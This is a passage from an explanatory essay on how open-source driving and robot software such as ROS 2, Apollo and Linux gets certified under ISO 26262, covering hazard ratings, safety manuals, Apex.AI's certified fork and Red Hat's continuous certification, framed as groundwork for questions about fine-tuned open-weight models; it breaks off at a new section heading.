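# Safety certification of open-source driving and robot software, and what it implies for fine-tuned open-weight models

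## What functional-safety certification is, and what open source and open weights are

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a sensor reporting the wrong steering angle, a controller freezing, or a programming error turning a motor the wrong way. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It suits an industry in which carmakers order parts from suppliers and their contracts specify who does which safety work.

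Much of the software that now steers cars and robots is open source, which means anyone may download and change it. Autoware and Apollo are driving systems, the first maintained by a non-profit foundation and the second by the Chinese company Baidu. Other examples are openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai that people install in cars they already own, and ROS (the Robot Operating System), a collection of libraries and tools for building robots. Some AI developers similarly publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, and other people then fine-tune the models by training them further on their own data.

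When someone changes open-source driving or robot software and a machine running it hurts a person, who had to show that it was safe, and who is responsible for the harm? Can any of the arrangements that engineers, companies and regulators have developed for such software settle these questions for an open-weight AI model that someone else has fine-tuned?

### The safety lifecycle

A team that follows ISO 26262 works through a fixed series of steps, called the safety lifecycle, from the first description of a system to its production and repair. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues (2018) carried out the early steps for an invented but typical steering system, in which the steering wheel has no direct mechanical link to the front wheels in normal operation. They used the standard's 2011 edition and did the work for the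 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

The team first described what the system does, then carried out a hazard analysis, which asks how the system could go wrong. They identified six hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, including the car changing direction with no command from the driver or any other system. They rated each hazard with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. From the six hazards they derived five safety goals, which are requirements on the vehicle as a whole. For the steering hazard, the goal is that the system must prevent self-steering in any direction under all operating conditions.

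These goals are too broad for a programmer to implement, so the next step is to break them down. The team found 760 possible causes of an unsafe steering command, from a failed angle sensor to electrical arcing from a neighbouring part. Software errors accounted for 31 of them. The analysis led to 81 functional safety requirements, which cover tasks such as detecting a fault, warning the driver and moving the system to a safe state. Requirements then shape the design. In one layout that Becker and colleagues sketch, three controllers compute the steering command separately and vote, and the system cuts off any controller that disagrees with the other two.

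Their study ends here. In a real project, the engineers go on to write hardware and software requirements, build the parts, and verify them level by level back up to the safety goals. Engineers draw the process as a V because, in the words of *Apply ISO 26262 and ASIL levels*, a tutorial by the chip designer Arm, "each design phase is paired with a corresponding test phase". A requirement takes the strictest ASIL of any safety goal it serves, as does the software that implements it.

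Hardware and software need different kinds of evidence. Chips fail at random, at rates engineers can estimate. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives the target for an ASIL D function as at most 10 dangerous random failures in a billion hours. Software does not wear out. Its errors come from wrong requirements or coding mistakes and are present from the first day, and nobody can test a large program exhaustively. Having separate teams write the same program is of limited help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Schildbach therefore reports wide agreement that the development process matters most for software quality and that testing the finished program cannot replace it. Anyone can inspect open-source code, but it often lacks the requirements, review records and traced tests that would document its development process.

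At the end, the developer assembles a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, backed by evidence from all the earlier steps. An assessor then judges whether the team has achieved functional safety. According to 42how, an automotive engineering site, the assessor considers the results of earlier document reviews and process audits, and the reviewers must be independent of the work they review. Even for ASIL D, the assessor can come from another department of the same company, provided that the department under review does not control the assessor's management, budget or release decisions.

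### How a hazard gets its rating

An ASIL depends on three judgements. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Becker and colleagues take E4 to mean more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how well the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm.

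Suppose a car's steering turns sharply by itself at 100 to 130 km/h on a motorway. Becker and colleagues expect the car to roll over, so the severity is S3. People often drive at these speeds on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The driver can do little about the fault, so the controllability is C3. In the standard's table, only this combination gives ASIL D.

In Schildbach's shortcut, adding the three numbers gives the same rating as the table. Here the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which means D. A sum of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero for any of the three factors, means "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good engineering practice is enough. Lowering any one factor by one step, to S2, E3 or C2, therefore lowers the rating from D to C. Becker and colleagues rated the self-steering hazard in fourteen driving situations, and five of those situations illustrate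 the rule.

| Situation when the car steers by itself | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 100 to 130 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Motorway, 130 km/h or more | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Country road, under 40 km/h | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Car park, pedestrians present | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Car park, no pedestrians | 0 | 4 | 1 | none | QM |

In the second row, the faster car gets the milder rating because people spend less time at such speeds. A hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any situation, so self-steering is still ASIL D. These ratings depend on judgement. An engineer who decides that drivers could normally cope with a failure, and writes C2 instead of C3, lowers the rating without any change to the car. Schildbach concedes that identifying risks "cannot be an exact science". According to Arm, many carmakers default to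 ASIL D wherever a passenger could be harmed.

Controllability also assumes that somebody is driving, and how far that holds depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. At level 4 the system does all the driving and needs no human to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. openpilot is a level 2 system, while Autoware and Apollo aim for level 4. Schildbach points out that from level 3 upwards the controllability class will generally rise to C3, since the person in the car may be unable to do anything. In the country-road row above, C3 would raise the rating for the same fault in the same car from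 C to D.

### What "certified" can mean

A company that makes a component, say a microcontroller or an operating system, can pay an assessment firm such as one of Germany's TÜV companies to examine it against ISO 26262 and issue a certificate. This private certificate covers only that component, holds only under stated assumptions about how the buyer will use it, and does not give anyone permission to sell a car.

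Type approval is permission to sell a type of vehicle. In the European Union, Japan and many other places, a government authority must grant it before the manufacturer can put the vehicle on the market. The authority checks the vehicle against regulations, many of them agreed at the United Nations.

The United States does not require type approval. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency neither approves vehicle types nor certifies vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards. They must use "reasonable care" in doing so, and face civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards, through a testing programme it has run since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls this "trust-but verify", and UN type approval "verify-but-trust". The federal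 standards are also separate from ISO 26262. The handbook's list of separately sold equipment that needs certification includes tyres, brake hoses, child seats and motorcycle helmets, but no driving software. Equipment not on the list needs no certificate, but its manufacturer must still notify owners and provide a remedy if it turns out to have a safety defect.

Finally, a project can state in its own documentation that it follows ISO 26262, as openpilot has done. The statement may be true, but no assessor or authority vouches for it, so readers have to check it against the code and tests.

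None of these routes turns ISO 26262 into law. The foreword to the current edition (ISO, 2018) refers to "the voluntary nature of standards". Schildbach, describing the situation as of 2018, calls the standard's legal relevance "indirect". In the EU, a manufacturer was liable for damage from a defective product even without fault. Some countries, including Germany, excused a manufacturer that could prove the defect was unavoidable given the technology of the day, and experts treated ISO 26262 as a more or less complete statement of that technology. In American courts, a manufacturer was much better placed if its safety work matched or exceeded industry best practice. Hardly any case law involved the standard, and Schildbach expected most lawsuits to settle out of court.

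The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and a third is being drafted. ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week vote on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management, on October 14, 2026, and put Part 10, the guidelines, to a vote the same day. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from the safety-testing company, predicted that the new edition would not appear before 2027, which now looks right because the votes run into January. The drafts cover only series-production road vehicles. Robot makers instead follow machinery standards and IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard from which ISO 26262 was derived. The drafts also exclude "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. A driving system can work as designed and still be unsafe, and a separate standard, ISO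 21448, covers that risk.

### Open source and open weights

An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and pass on a program for any purpose, including commercial ones. Autoware and Apollo use the Apache 2.0 licence and openpilot uses the MIT licence. Both licences have few conditions, mainly that people keep the copyright and licence notices. They also provide the software "as is", without warranty, and disclaim liability. A fork is an altered copy of a project's code that other people maintain themselves. Those people are downstream of the original project, which is called upstream. The integrator is whoever builds the code into a complete product and puts it into use.

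ISO 26262 does not forbid open-source code. Schildbach reads it as allowing external modules, including open-source ones, if they were developed to the necessary safety standards. Most were not, and Schildbach notes that work on automated vehicles often relies heavily on such tools and libraries. Also, when a carmaker buys software under ISO 26262, it and the supplier agree in writing who will do each safety task, following rules in Part 8. A volunteer who wrote an open-source library has no such agreement with the carmaker and may not even know the company exists. The integrator must do the missing safety work unless someone else takes it on.

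An open-weight model is a set of numbers, often billions of them, together with a fairly short program that combines those numbers with the user's input to produce an output. Anyone can download the numbers, run the model and alter it. But many developers do not release the training data and training code, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses, so an open-weight model is often not open source in the sense given above.

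The bigger difference is that source code is much easier to inspect than weights. In openpilot's code, a programmer can find the lines that limit how hard the software may turn the steering wheel and change the limit. A reviewer can then compare the old and new files to see exactly what changed. A language model's weights contain no such lines, so developers change its behaviour by fine-tuning it. A training program runs the model on new examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Even a short run can shift every weight slightly. A reviewer can list all the shifts and still not know which behaviours have changed, or whether any of those changes affect safety. Interpretability researchers can trace some behaviours to particular parts of a network, but nobody can yet read a change in weights the way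 a programmer reads a change in code.

openpilot's developers publish both the driving software's source code and the trained weights of the neural network that decides where the car should go. That code checks each steering command against fixed limits before the car receives it.

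## Certifying a component before its vehicle is known

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and its supplier divide the safety work in a written development interface agreement, which also lists the documents they will exchange. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) requires the division to cover every phase of the product's life, from the first concept to scrapping. It applies the same rules at each level of the supply chain, so a subcontractor needs such an agreement with the supplier above it. The customer must also evaluate whether the supplier can do safety work at the required ASIL.

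An open-source project usually has no customer to sign an agreement with, and the developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position with the people who download it.

ISO 26262 requires no agreement for off-the-shelf software if somebody qualifies the finished component, which has its own rules, or if the developer builds it to the standard as a safety element out of context. ISO's examples of such software are communication software, operating systems and libraries.

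### Working from assumptions

A safety element out of context is a component that a supplier develops to ISO 26262 before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. In an ordinary project, engineers derive the safety requirements from the hazards of a particular vehicle, as Becker, Brewer and colleagues did for their steering system. Here the supplier has to assume what a typical vehicle would require of the component, and at what ASIL. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, calls these "assumed safety requirements". The supplier then designs, codes and tests the component as rigorously as if a customer had set the requirements, and writes a safety case to show that the component meets them.

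The supplier also has to make assumptions about the component's surroundings, called assumptions of use, for example that the underlying operating system is safe or that the program calling the component checks its error codes. The supplier writes both lists into a safety manual, together with instructions for installing and testing the component, and delivers the manual with the software.

Once the vehicle is known, the integrator's engineers work out its real requirements and compare them with those the supplier assumed. They check each assumption of use against their design. Where something does not match, ZVEI gives them two choices. They can add a safety measure that closes the gap or conclude that the component is unsuitable. They must build any safety function that the vehicle needs and the component lacks, and justify every departure from the manual. They must also deal with component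 functions that the vehicle does not need, for instance by making sure they stay switched off.

The safety manual thus partly replaces the missing agreement. Two companies negotiating an agreement can ask each other questions, but a supplier writes the manual alone, for integrators it does not know, and may never learn whether a particular one has read it.

### One missing message

Suppose a company certifies a component that passes messages between programs in a car. The company guarantees that any message that arrives is complete and unaltered, but it cannot guarantee that a message will arrive, because the sending program might crash. The safety manual therefore includes the assumption of use that the receiver detects a missing message within 100 ms.

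A carmaker uses the component to send a list of nearby objects from the camera program to the emergency-braking program every 50 ms. To satisfy the assumption, the carmaker's programmers need to add a timer to the braking program that resets with each new message. If the timer reaches 100 ms, the program treats the camera as lost, warns the driver and stops relying on the last list.

Now suppose the programmers leave the timer out. While the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the camera program reports a clear road and then crashes. The braking program keeps using that report. A second and a half later the car has gone 42 metres and somebody has stepped into the road, but the car does not brake. The message component has not malfunctioned, and its certificate is still accurate. But the supplier's safety evidence counts only if every applicable assumption holds, and without the timer one does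 not. The carmaker was responsible for closing this gap in its safety case.

Including the timer might not be enough either, because the supplier chose 100 ms without knowing this car. If the carmaker's analysis shows that the brakes must react to a lost camera within 50 ms, the carmaker needs a faster check, and the camera program has to send its list more often.

Real manuals contain similar assumptions. Eclipse S-CORE, which a group of automotive companies founded in September 2024, is an open-source software platform for the computers in cars. Its draft *Platform Safety Manual* lists more than 80 assumptions about the user. One is titled "No notification on termination of producer", where the producer is the sending program. Another reads "No guarantees for notifications".

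### How Apex.AI certified a version of ROS 2

Carmakers and robot companies have long used ROS for prototypes and then thrown the code away before production. Apex.AI, which Jan Becker and Dejan Pangercic founded in 2017 after years of contributing to ROS, set out to change that. It forked ROS 2, the redesigned second generation, and sold the result as Apex.OS, a framework that runs on top of an operating system and lets a car's programs exchange messages and run on schedule. Robotics and Automation News (2021) reported in April that TÜV NORD had certified Apex.OS to ASIL D. Becker told the site: "It was a longstanding belief that open-source code was not certifiable."

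*How Apex.AI Certified ROS 2 According to ISO 26262 ASIL-D* (Pangercic, 2021) describes how the team began by making the software smaller. The team selected 24 packages, some from ROS 2 and some of its own, with about 65,000 lines of code in total, and cut features from them. The ROS community had published more than 80,000 packages, according to *Apex.OS* (Becker, 2021).

Apex.AI's programmers next dealt with two behaviours in ROS 2 that are harmless in most programs but dangerous in a car, where either could delay a braking command. ROS 2 requested memory while it was running, which can take an unpredictable time and can fail if no memory is left. It also made blocking calls, in which one part of a program waits for another, possibly for ever. The programmers rewrote the code to reserve its memory at start-up, and replaced the standard C++ strings, containers and locks with their own versions,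 including locks that stop waiting after a time limit. Error handling was harder, because C++ itself requests memory whenever a program raises an exception. The team patched the system's memory function to meet those requests from a pool set aside in advance. They found no good commercial tool for spotting forbidden requests and calls, so they wrote one that flags them while the tests run.

That tool can only catch a violation in code that some test executes, so the tests had to run all the code. Apex.AI's tests ran every statement and took every branch both ways. They also achieved full modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter criterion that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, the rule "brake if an object is close and the car is moving" needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false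 and one with only the second false. ROS 2 and Apex.AI's additions came with about 1,500 tests, and the team had to write about 3,000 more.

ROS 2 also had no formal requirements, so there was nothing to test the code against. Apex.AI's engineers wrote several hundred and traced each one to code and tests, which exposed errors. For example, a sleep function was required to return immediately when given a zero or negative wait time. It did not, so the team corrected the function and its tests.

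Finally, the team examined how each public function could fail and with what effect. They found 17 real problems and added 33 safety requirements. They also wrote 40 restrictions and 25 recommendations into the safety manual, which moved part of the remaining risk to the customer. One possible failure was a program taking longer than expected to send a message. Apex.AI addressed this with a program template that alerts the user when a cycle overruns its time limit, which protects only customers who use the template.

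The work took 14 person-years and more than $5 million, or over $75 for each line of code. The company submitted about 100 documents, totaling some 2,000 pages, and TÜV NORD audited them in five rounds. ROS 2 was free, and nearly all of this money went to hardening it and producing evidence that its original developers had never needed.

### What the certificate covers

TÜV NORD certified Apex.OS Cert as a safety element out of context for uses up to ASIL D. Becker's slides show it running on QNX for Safety, a commercial operating system. Apex.AI also sold plain Apex.OS, but Joe Speed of Apex.AI said in *Making ROS 2 Automotive-Ready* (Wong, 2022) that Apex.OS Cert was the certified version. Apex.Middleware, the company's software for passing messages between programs, was not due for certification until 2022. The certificate does not cover the driving software that customers write on top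 of Apex.OS Cert, or the car.

The certificate does not cover ROS 2 itself either. Pangercic (2021), in *ROS 2 ISO 26262 Certification and Thank You*, told the ROS community that the certificate would remove "the only real argument against using ROS in production". That is true only for people who buy the certified fork. When ln879044, a driving-software engineer, asked on the same forum how to get ROS through ISO 26262, one user replied that ordinary ROS 2 had no certification and most likely never would without a great deal of work, and suggested keeping ROS out of the safety-critical parts of the system. Another user asked Pangercic about contributing the improvements back to ROS 2. That would have given everyone better code, but not a certified ROS 2, since the project would still need its own requirements, safety manual and audits, and would have to update them with every volunteer's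 contribution. Apex.AI's own *From ROS 2 Prototype to Production-Ready System* describes ROS 2 as never designed for safety-critical systems.

An assessor examines a particular release, so the assessment does not automatically cover later versions of the fork. According to Demaitre (2021), in *Apex.AI Raises Series B Round for ROS Based Autonomous Vehicle Operating System*, the product went from version 1.0 in early 2020 to 1.2 by the end of 2021. Apex.AI has said that it keeps the fork in step with new ROS 2 releases, so it has to keep re-examining new code. The product is now called Apex.Grace, and Apex.AI still advertises ASIL D on the current product page, *Apex.Grace*, without giving a version number. A buyer would need to see the certificate and safety manual for the exact release it intends to use.

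### Linux and a shared platform

Red Hat, which sells supported versions of Linux, has taken the same approach. CentOS's *Continuous certification* describes the company's effort, with the assessment firm exida, to certify Red Hat In-Vehicle OS as a safety element out of context up to ASIL B. The certification applies only to Red Hat's product, not to AutoSD, the open version Red Hat builds it from. Carmakers must certify their own use of it on their own hardware, with whatever help their contract with Red Hat provides. Speed said in June 2022 that ASIL B would suit some systems in a car but not steering or braking.

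Eclipse S-CORE is trying the more unusual approach of doing the safety work in the open-source project itself. Its *Platform Safety Plan*, also a draft, sets ASIL B as the target and omits the development interface agreement because "all contributors are seen as part of the project team". Anybody can propose a change, but only committers, who must have training in functional safety, can accept one. People who approve changes to safety-related files also need a year of professional practice. A timeline from ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical uses of Linux, shows seven process audits of S-CORE and its forerunner between 2024 and 2026.

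This covers the contributors, but a carmaker that uses S-CORE still has no supplier. The project leaves the hazard analysis, most of the system-level work, and production and operation to the integrator. Eclipse S-CORE's *Handbook* says that no commercial entity assumes liability for the results. Companies intend to fill that gap. VDA's memorandum *Automotive Grade Open Source Software Ecosystem* contains a declaration by suppliers and software vendors that they will sell products based on the shared code. Auto Innovations' *ETAS launches open auto software* reports that the software company ETAS plans to offer integration support, long-term maintenance and certification. A carmaker could then sign an agreement with ETAS much as it would with any other supplier.

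### Does a certified part mislead people about the whole?

People may take the certification of one part to mean that the whole car is safe. The publicity for Apex.OS shows how easily this could happen. Robotics and Automation News reported that certification made the technology ready for production vehicles, and Becker said that the software "targets failure rates so low that they cannot be expressed statistically". Software does not fail at random as chips do, so it has no such failure rate. TÜV NORD instead had evidence about how the team worked and what it tested. Pangercic's slides give a better sense of proportion. They reproduce a list by Motional, a driverless-car company, of what an automated vehicle needs. Certifying the code to ISO 26262 is one entry, along with others such as a hazard analysis, backup systems, road testing and a plan for handling incidents.

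Defenders of the method can reply that the assumptions of use are meant to prevent this mistake. The supplier offers only a conditional guarantee and lists what it has not covered. The integrator must validate the assumptions in the real vehicle, and an assessor examining that vehicle's safety case should notice if the validation is missing.

I find this reply convincing for a carmaker with a safety department and much less so for anybody else.

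ZVEI itself warns that integrators can easily overlook the work a safety manual requires of them, and Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a testing company's explanation of the concept, describes it as often misunderstood. Someone who installs the software in a single robot or a privately owned car may have no assessor to notice an assumption that was never checked. The manual also covers only the failures that the supplier thought of. Apex.AI's 40 restrictions came from its engineers' analysis, so even a customer who read them carefully would not learn from them about a hazard the engineers had missed.

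## Qualifying open-source code that was not written to the standard

Apex.AI got its version of ROS 2 certified by rewriting parts of it and producing the missing evidence. Most companies that want open-source code in a car would rather use the code unchanged. ISO 26262 makes this hard because it requires so much evidence from the development process. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists 83 methods for designing, coding and testing software that the standard then required. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard requires evidence for each software component, including safety requirements, unit verification and integration tests.

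Open-source contributors may work carefully, but they rarely write down beforehand what a function must do. A later reader can see that a function returns zero when its input is missing, but can't tell whether it should.

Tabani et al. (2019), in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262 Software Guidelines*, measured the code of Baidu's Apollo against many of the standard's recommendations on design, implementation and testing. They pointed out that much driving software was written for the mainstream market, with no critical use in mind. Baidu has released several major versions since, so their measurements describe an old Apollo. After an audit of finished code, programmers can split up an overcomplicated function or add a missing test, but they cannot go back and write the requirements first.

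The ISO standard lets a team depart from a requirement if it can give a reason why the departure is acceptable and the reason passes an evaluation. A team can also replace a listed method with another one that it can justify. Much of the dispute over open-source code is about which reasons an assessor should accept.

### Clause 12 and the 2024 extension

Under Clause 12 of Part 8, engineers qualify an existing software component by first specifying what it must do, its interfaces, its configuration, its reaction to abnormal conditions and its known bugs. They then test it against the specification, both in normal operation and when something fails, and show that none of the known bugs could cause a violation of a safety requirement. For ASIL D they also measure how much of the code the tests run. They do not have to reconstruct how its developers worked, but the qualification holds only as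 long as nobody changes the code.

Qualification suits small components with a clear job, such as a cosine function, whose correct output does not depend on who wrote it. Red Hat's first certificate for its in-vehicle Linux covered the Linux mathematics library, at ASIL B. exida's *Red Hat Achieves Major Milestone for In-Vehicle Linux w/ Functional Safety Certification* (2024) announced the certificate in June.

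An operating-system kernel has millions of lines of code, and its behaviour depends on timing, hardware and whatever else is running. In January 2024, ISO published a supplement for software of this kind, ISO/PAS 8926 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements*). The team rates the code on provenance (P1 to P3), which is how far it can trust the process that produced the code, and on complexity (C1 to C3), which is how hard it would be to find the faults. The two ratings determine what the team must do to qualify the code.

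| | P1: developed to a recognised standard | P2: gaps in the process, but acceptable ones | P3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: no sign of high complexity | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2: high complexity, but acceptable | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3: all other cases | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

For Class I, the team follows clause 12. Class II requires more work. If the available design documents lack enough detail, the engineers analyse the architecture retrospectively and break the component into parts, then check the component's suitability and verify its use in the new system. As exceptions to the table, the team may choose Class I for P1 and C2 if the development evidence is strong enough, and must use Class II for P2 and C1 if the process gaps require extra safety activities.

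In both classes the engineers also study how the component will behave in its new surroundings, including its interfaces, its timing and any functions that the car does not need but nobody can switch off. This work applies to one version in one configuration.

A team could reasonably rate a small compression library P2 and C1 if its maintainers follow no recognised standard but review and test every change. That rating leads to clause 12. The Linux kernel is much harder to rate. If a team rates it P3 and C3, the supplement advises against using it for functional safety. If the team can justify P2 or C2 instead, the kernel falls into Class II and qualification can start.

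Much therefore depends on how the team rates its own component. The team also chooses the complexity measures and sets the limit above which complexity becomes unmanageable. It must document its reasons, and independent reviewers may check them, but two competent teams could still classify the same kernel differently. As with severity and controllability, the method requires people to state their judgement but does not make it more exact.

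### Why years of use rarely count

Linux runs on billions of devices, and ISO 26262 accepts experience as evidence through the proven-in-use argument in clause 14 of Part 8. The team must analyse any modifications to the component and show from field data that the component has caused few enough incidents.

The standard requires the rate of observable incidents that could violate a safety goal to be below one per 100 million hours for ASIL B and one per billion hours for ASIL D, with 70% confidence. If incidents happen at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 70% confident that the true rate is below λ, the team needs this chance to be at most 0.3, so T must be at least 1.2/λ. That means 120 million hours without an incident for ASIL B and 1.2 billion for ASIL D.

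Suppose a carmaker has a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year, or about 7.7 million hours a week in total. They would reach the ASIL B figure in about 16 weeks and the ASIL D figure in about three years if the software stayed the same. If the carmaker shipped a new version every week, each version would collect about 6% of the hours needed for ASIL B before the next one replaced it. The carmaker could count hours from earlier versions only by showing that the changes did not matter, which takes much of the analysis that the proven-in-use argument was supposed to avoid.

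The proven-in-use argument is also harder to make for open-source projects, because they seldom know who runs their code or for how long, and nobody has to report failures to them. Hours of running on web servers are also weak evidence about a kernel that passes camera images to a braking program. *State of the art for "safe Linux"* (Ladkin, 2024), a safety consultant's post on a specialist mailing list, calls statistical validation of complex software in critical applications "a pipe dream" because of the amount and quality of evidence it would need. The argument works better for something like a small driver that a supplier has shipped unchanged for ten years.

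### Two ways to put Linux in a car

Engineers have tried for more than a decade to qualify Linux under functional-safety standards. SIL2LinuxMP, an industry project led by the Open Source Automation Development Lab, aimed for SIL 2, the second of the four levels in IEC 61508. It used that standard's route for software that was not developed in compliance with it, the counterpart of clause 12. The project did not produce a certificate. ELISA, which the Linux Foundation launched in 2019, built on its work.

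ELISA's main lesson is that the assessment Linux needs depends on which parts of the system carry the safety requirements. In *Safety Linux vs Safe(ty) Linux*, slides for an ELISA workshop, Ahmann and Albertella (2025) distinguish two designs. In "safe Linux", other parts of the system carry the safety requirements, and Linux only has to meet ordinary quality management requirements. In "safety Linux", the kernel itself carries safety requirements and must undergo a rigorous assessment. Their general rule is that safety makes sense only for a whole system, not for a component by itself.

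Designs of both kinds often include a watchdog, a separate device that repeatedly sends the Linux side a question and puts the system into a safe state if the answer is late or wrong. Ahmann and Albertella describe this as a way to gradually give Linux more safety-critical work. They also note that a carmaker has less influence over community maintainers than over a supplier and cannot easily train them, and that it is unclear who in a community would be liable.

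Sherwood (2024), whose company Codethink sells Linux engineering, wrote in the same mailing-list thread as Ladkin that he knew of no concrete findings from ELISA. He also understood that a rival product from the automotive software company Elektrobit demonstrated safety through a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems separately on one computer) and treated Linux as QM, which is "safe Linux" in ELISA's terms.

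Red Hat chose the "safety Linux" approach, and in May 2025 it announced that exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B as a safety element out of context. The first hardware the certificate covered was a Renesas chip, the R-Car S4. By the end of 2025 Red Hat had released version 1.0.0, for which it issued a security notice, *RHSA 2025:18625*. In October 2026 it announced a collaboration with Ferrous Systems to add safety-qualified tools for the Rust programming language.

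The certificate covers only part of the product, which Red Hat lists as the kernel's memory management, process scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and some drivers, along with a selected subset of the standard C library. Safety-critical programs may use only that subset of the library. The certificate also includes a claim of freedom from interference, meaning, for example, that a music player can share the kernel with an ASIL B program without being able to disturb it. Customers must build their systems from Red Hat's signed packages. They may read and change the source code, but the certificate does not cover a version they compile themselves.

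CentOS acknowledges that it starts with code from an open-source process that complies with no current safety standard. Red Hat extended clause 12 and ISO/PAS 8926 to make up for this with its own specifications, tests and reviews. It plans to renew this evidence with every update, largely through automation, so that exida can assess each new release quickly, an approach it calls continuous certification.

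Codethink, which has a competing system called CTRL OS, announced in May 2025 that exida had accepted its safety argument for uses up to ASIL D, two levels above Red Hat's (Codethink, 2025). In the assessment, exida examined what it called a baseline safety case (Moore, 2025, *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment*). A buyer would have to check how much of the finished product that safety case covers before comparing the two levels.

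### A patch that must ship tomorrow

Suppose exida certified a kernel last year, and a researcher now finds that an over-long network packet lets an attacker write into the kernel's memory. The fix is a three-line length check. A carmaker uses the same network code to carry camera data to a driver-assistance program, and attackers already know about the flaw.

Under the traditional approach, fixing a security vulnerability means certifying the system again, according to Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*. Certifying a complex system such as a car's operating system can take three to five years, and recertifying it after a small change can take most of a year. In the meantime, the carmaker can either keep a certified kernel with a known vulnerability or ship a repaired one without a current certificate.

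Continuous certification shortens the wait. Red Hat's engineers copy selected later improvements into a kernel based on version 5.14, so they can add the length check without moving to a newer kernel. They decide which evidence the change invalidates, rerun the automated tests on each supported chip, and write a new test that sends an over-long packet. Computers can do much of this work overnight.

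People still have to do some of the work. An engineer has to consider whether the check delays the camera data, or whether some sensor legitimately sends packets longer than the new limit. The assessor has to review the result. The carmaker then has to repeat its part for its own software and hardware, which Red Hat's certificate does not cover. Murrali (2025), in *Red Hat's Safety-Certified OS, Strategic Ecosystem Drive SDV Revolution*, reports that maintenance patches normally come every quarter, minor releases every year and a major update every three years. CentOS promises recertification in "a fraction of the existing timeline", but even a tenth of nine months is almost four weeks.

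The carmaker will probably have to ship the patch before it is certified, which is the right order when attackers know about the hole. An attacker who controls the kernel can interfere with any safety function that depends on it, so last year's certificate is little assurance of safety. No law requires the private certificate for selling the car, although type-approval rules may govern the update. The carmaker should still record why it judged the patch safe enough to ship, test the functions the patch affects, and close the gap in its safety case afterwards. If the hole were in the music player, the carmaker could update that program and leave the certified kernel alone, provided the freedom-from-interference claim holds.

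### Evidence written afterwards

Critics object that all this evidence is produced after the code is written. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025), a post on a software-engineering blog, describes how Red Hat treated the Linux manual pages as the specification, extracted requirements from them and wrote tests to match. Red Hat still seemed to need to trace the requirements to the code. The author had never seen manual pages used formally this way, and warned that source code specifies what a program does, not what it is supposed to do. Manual pages that somebody wrote by looking at the code can have the same weakness. If the code is wrong, the requirement may repeat the mistake and the test will pass.

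The amount of testing is another worry. From rough counts of the kernel's functions and options, the author guessed that Linux would need about 24,000 test files, before counting combinations of options, and suspected even that was low. A commenter named Luca, who had worked on a certified product with about 10,000 lines of code, called an ASIL B Linux "a joke" and asked how anyone could have tested every unit of something so large. In aviation, *System-Level Safety and Certification Implications of Linux in Airborne Avionics* raises a related objection for the two strictest software levels: the kernel does so much in the background that engineers struggle to limit its behaviour and freeze it.

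In 2024 Ladkin advised conforming to the existing standards and getting a certificate from a recognised assessor, since most courts would accept a client's reliance on the certificate as due diligence. Other companies had written certified kernels from scratch during the years people spent discussing Linux. *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (Sherwood, 2025) reproduces a later exchange in which Ladkin asked whether using CTRL OS would cost a developer less than writing the needed functions, and which choice would give the better product.

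Red Hat has since obtained the kind of certificate that Ladkin recommended. By Red Hat's account, the assessor, exida, helped develop the new approach as well as validate it. Red Hat's announcement also includes a long tribute from exida's Jonathan Moore, who wrote the CTRL OS assessment. Assessors often advise their clients, and none of this shows that the assessment was lax, but a carmaker relying on the certificate should ask to read the assessment report.

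A better defense of writing evidence after the code is that ISO/PAS 8926 explicitly calls for retrospective analysis when design information is missing, so the method no longer depends on a private agreement between vendor and assessor. Writing requirements late can also expose real faults. It did so in ROS 2 because Apex.AI's engineers had to ask what the software should do in a car, which its original developers had never considered.

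The same check would help settle the argument about Linux. If Red Hat published the kernel defects it found through its requirements and tests, outsiders could judge whether it had examined the code or only described it.

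## When software works as designed and is still unsafe

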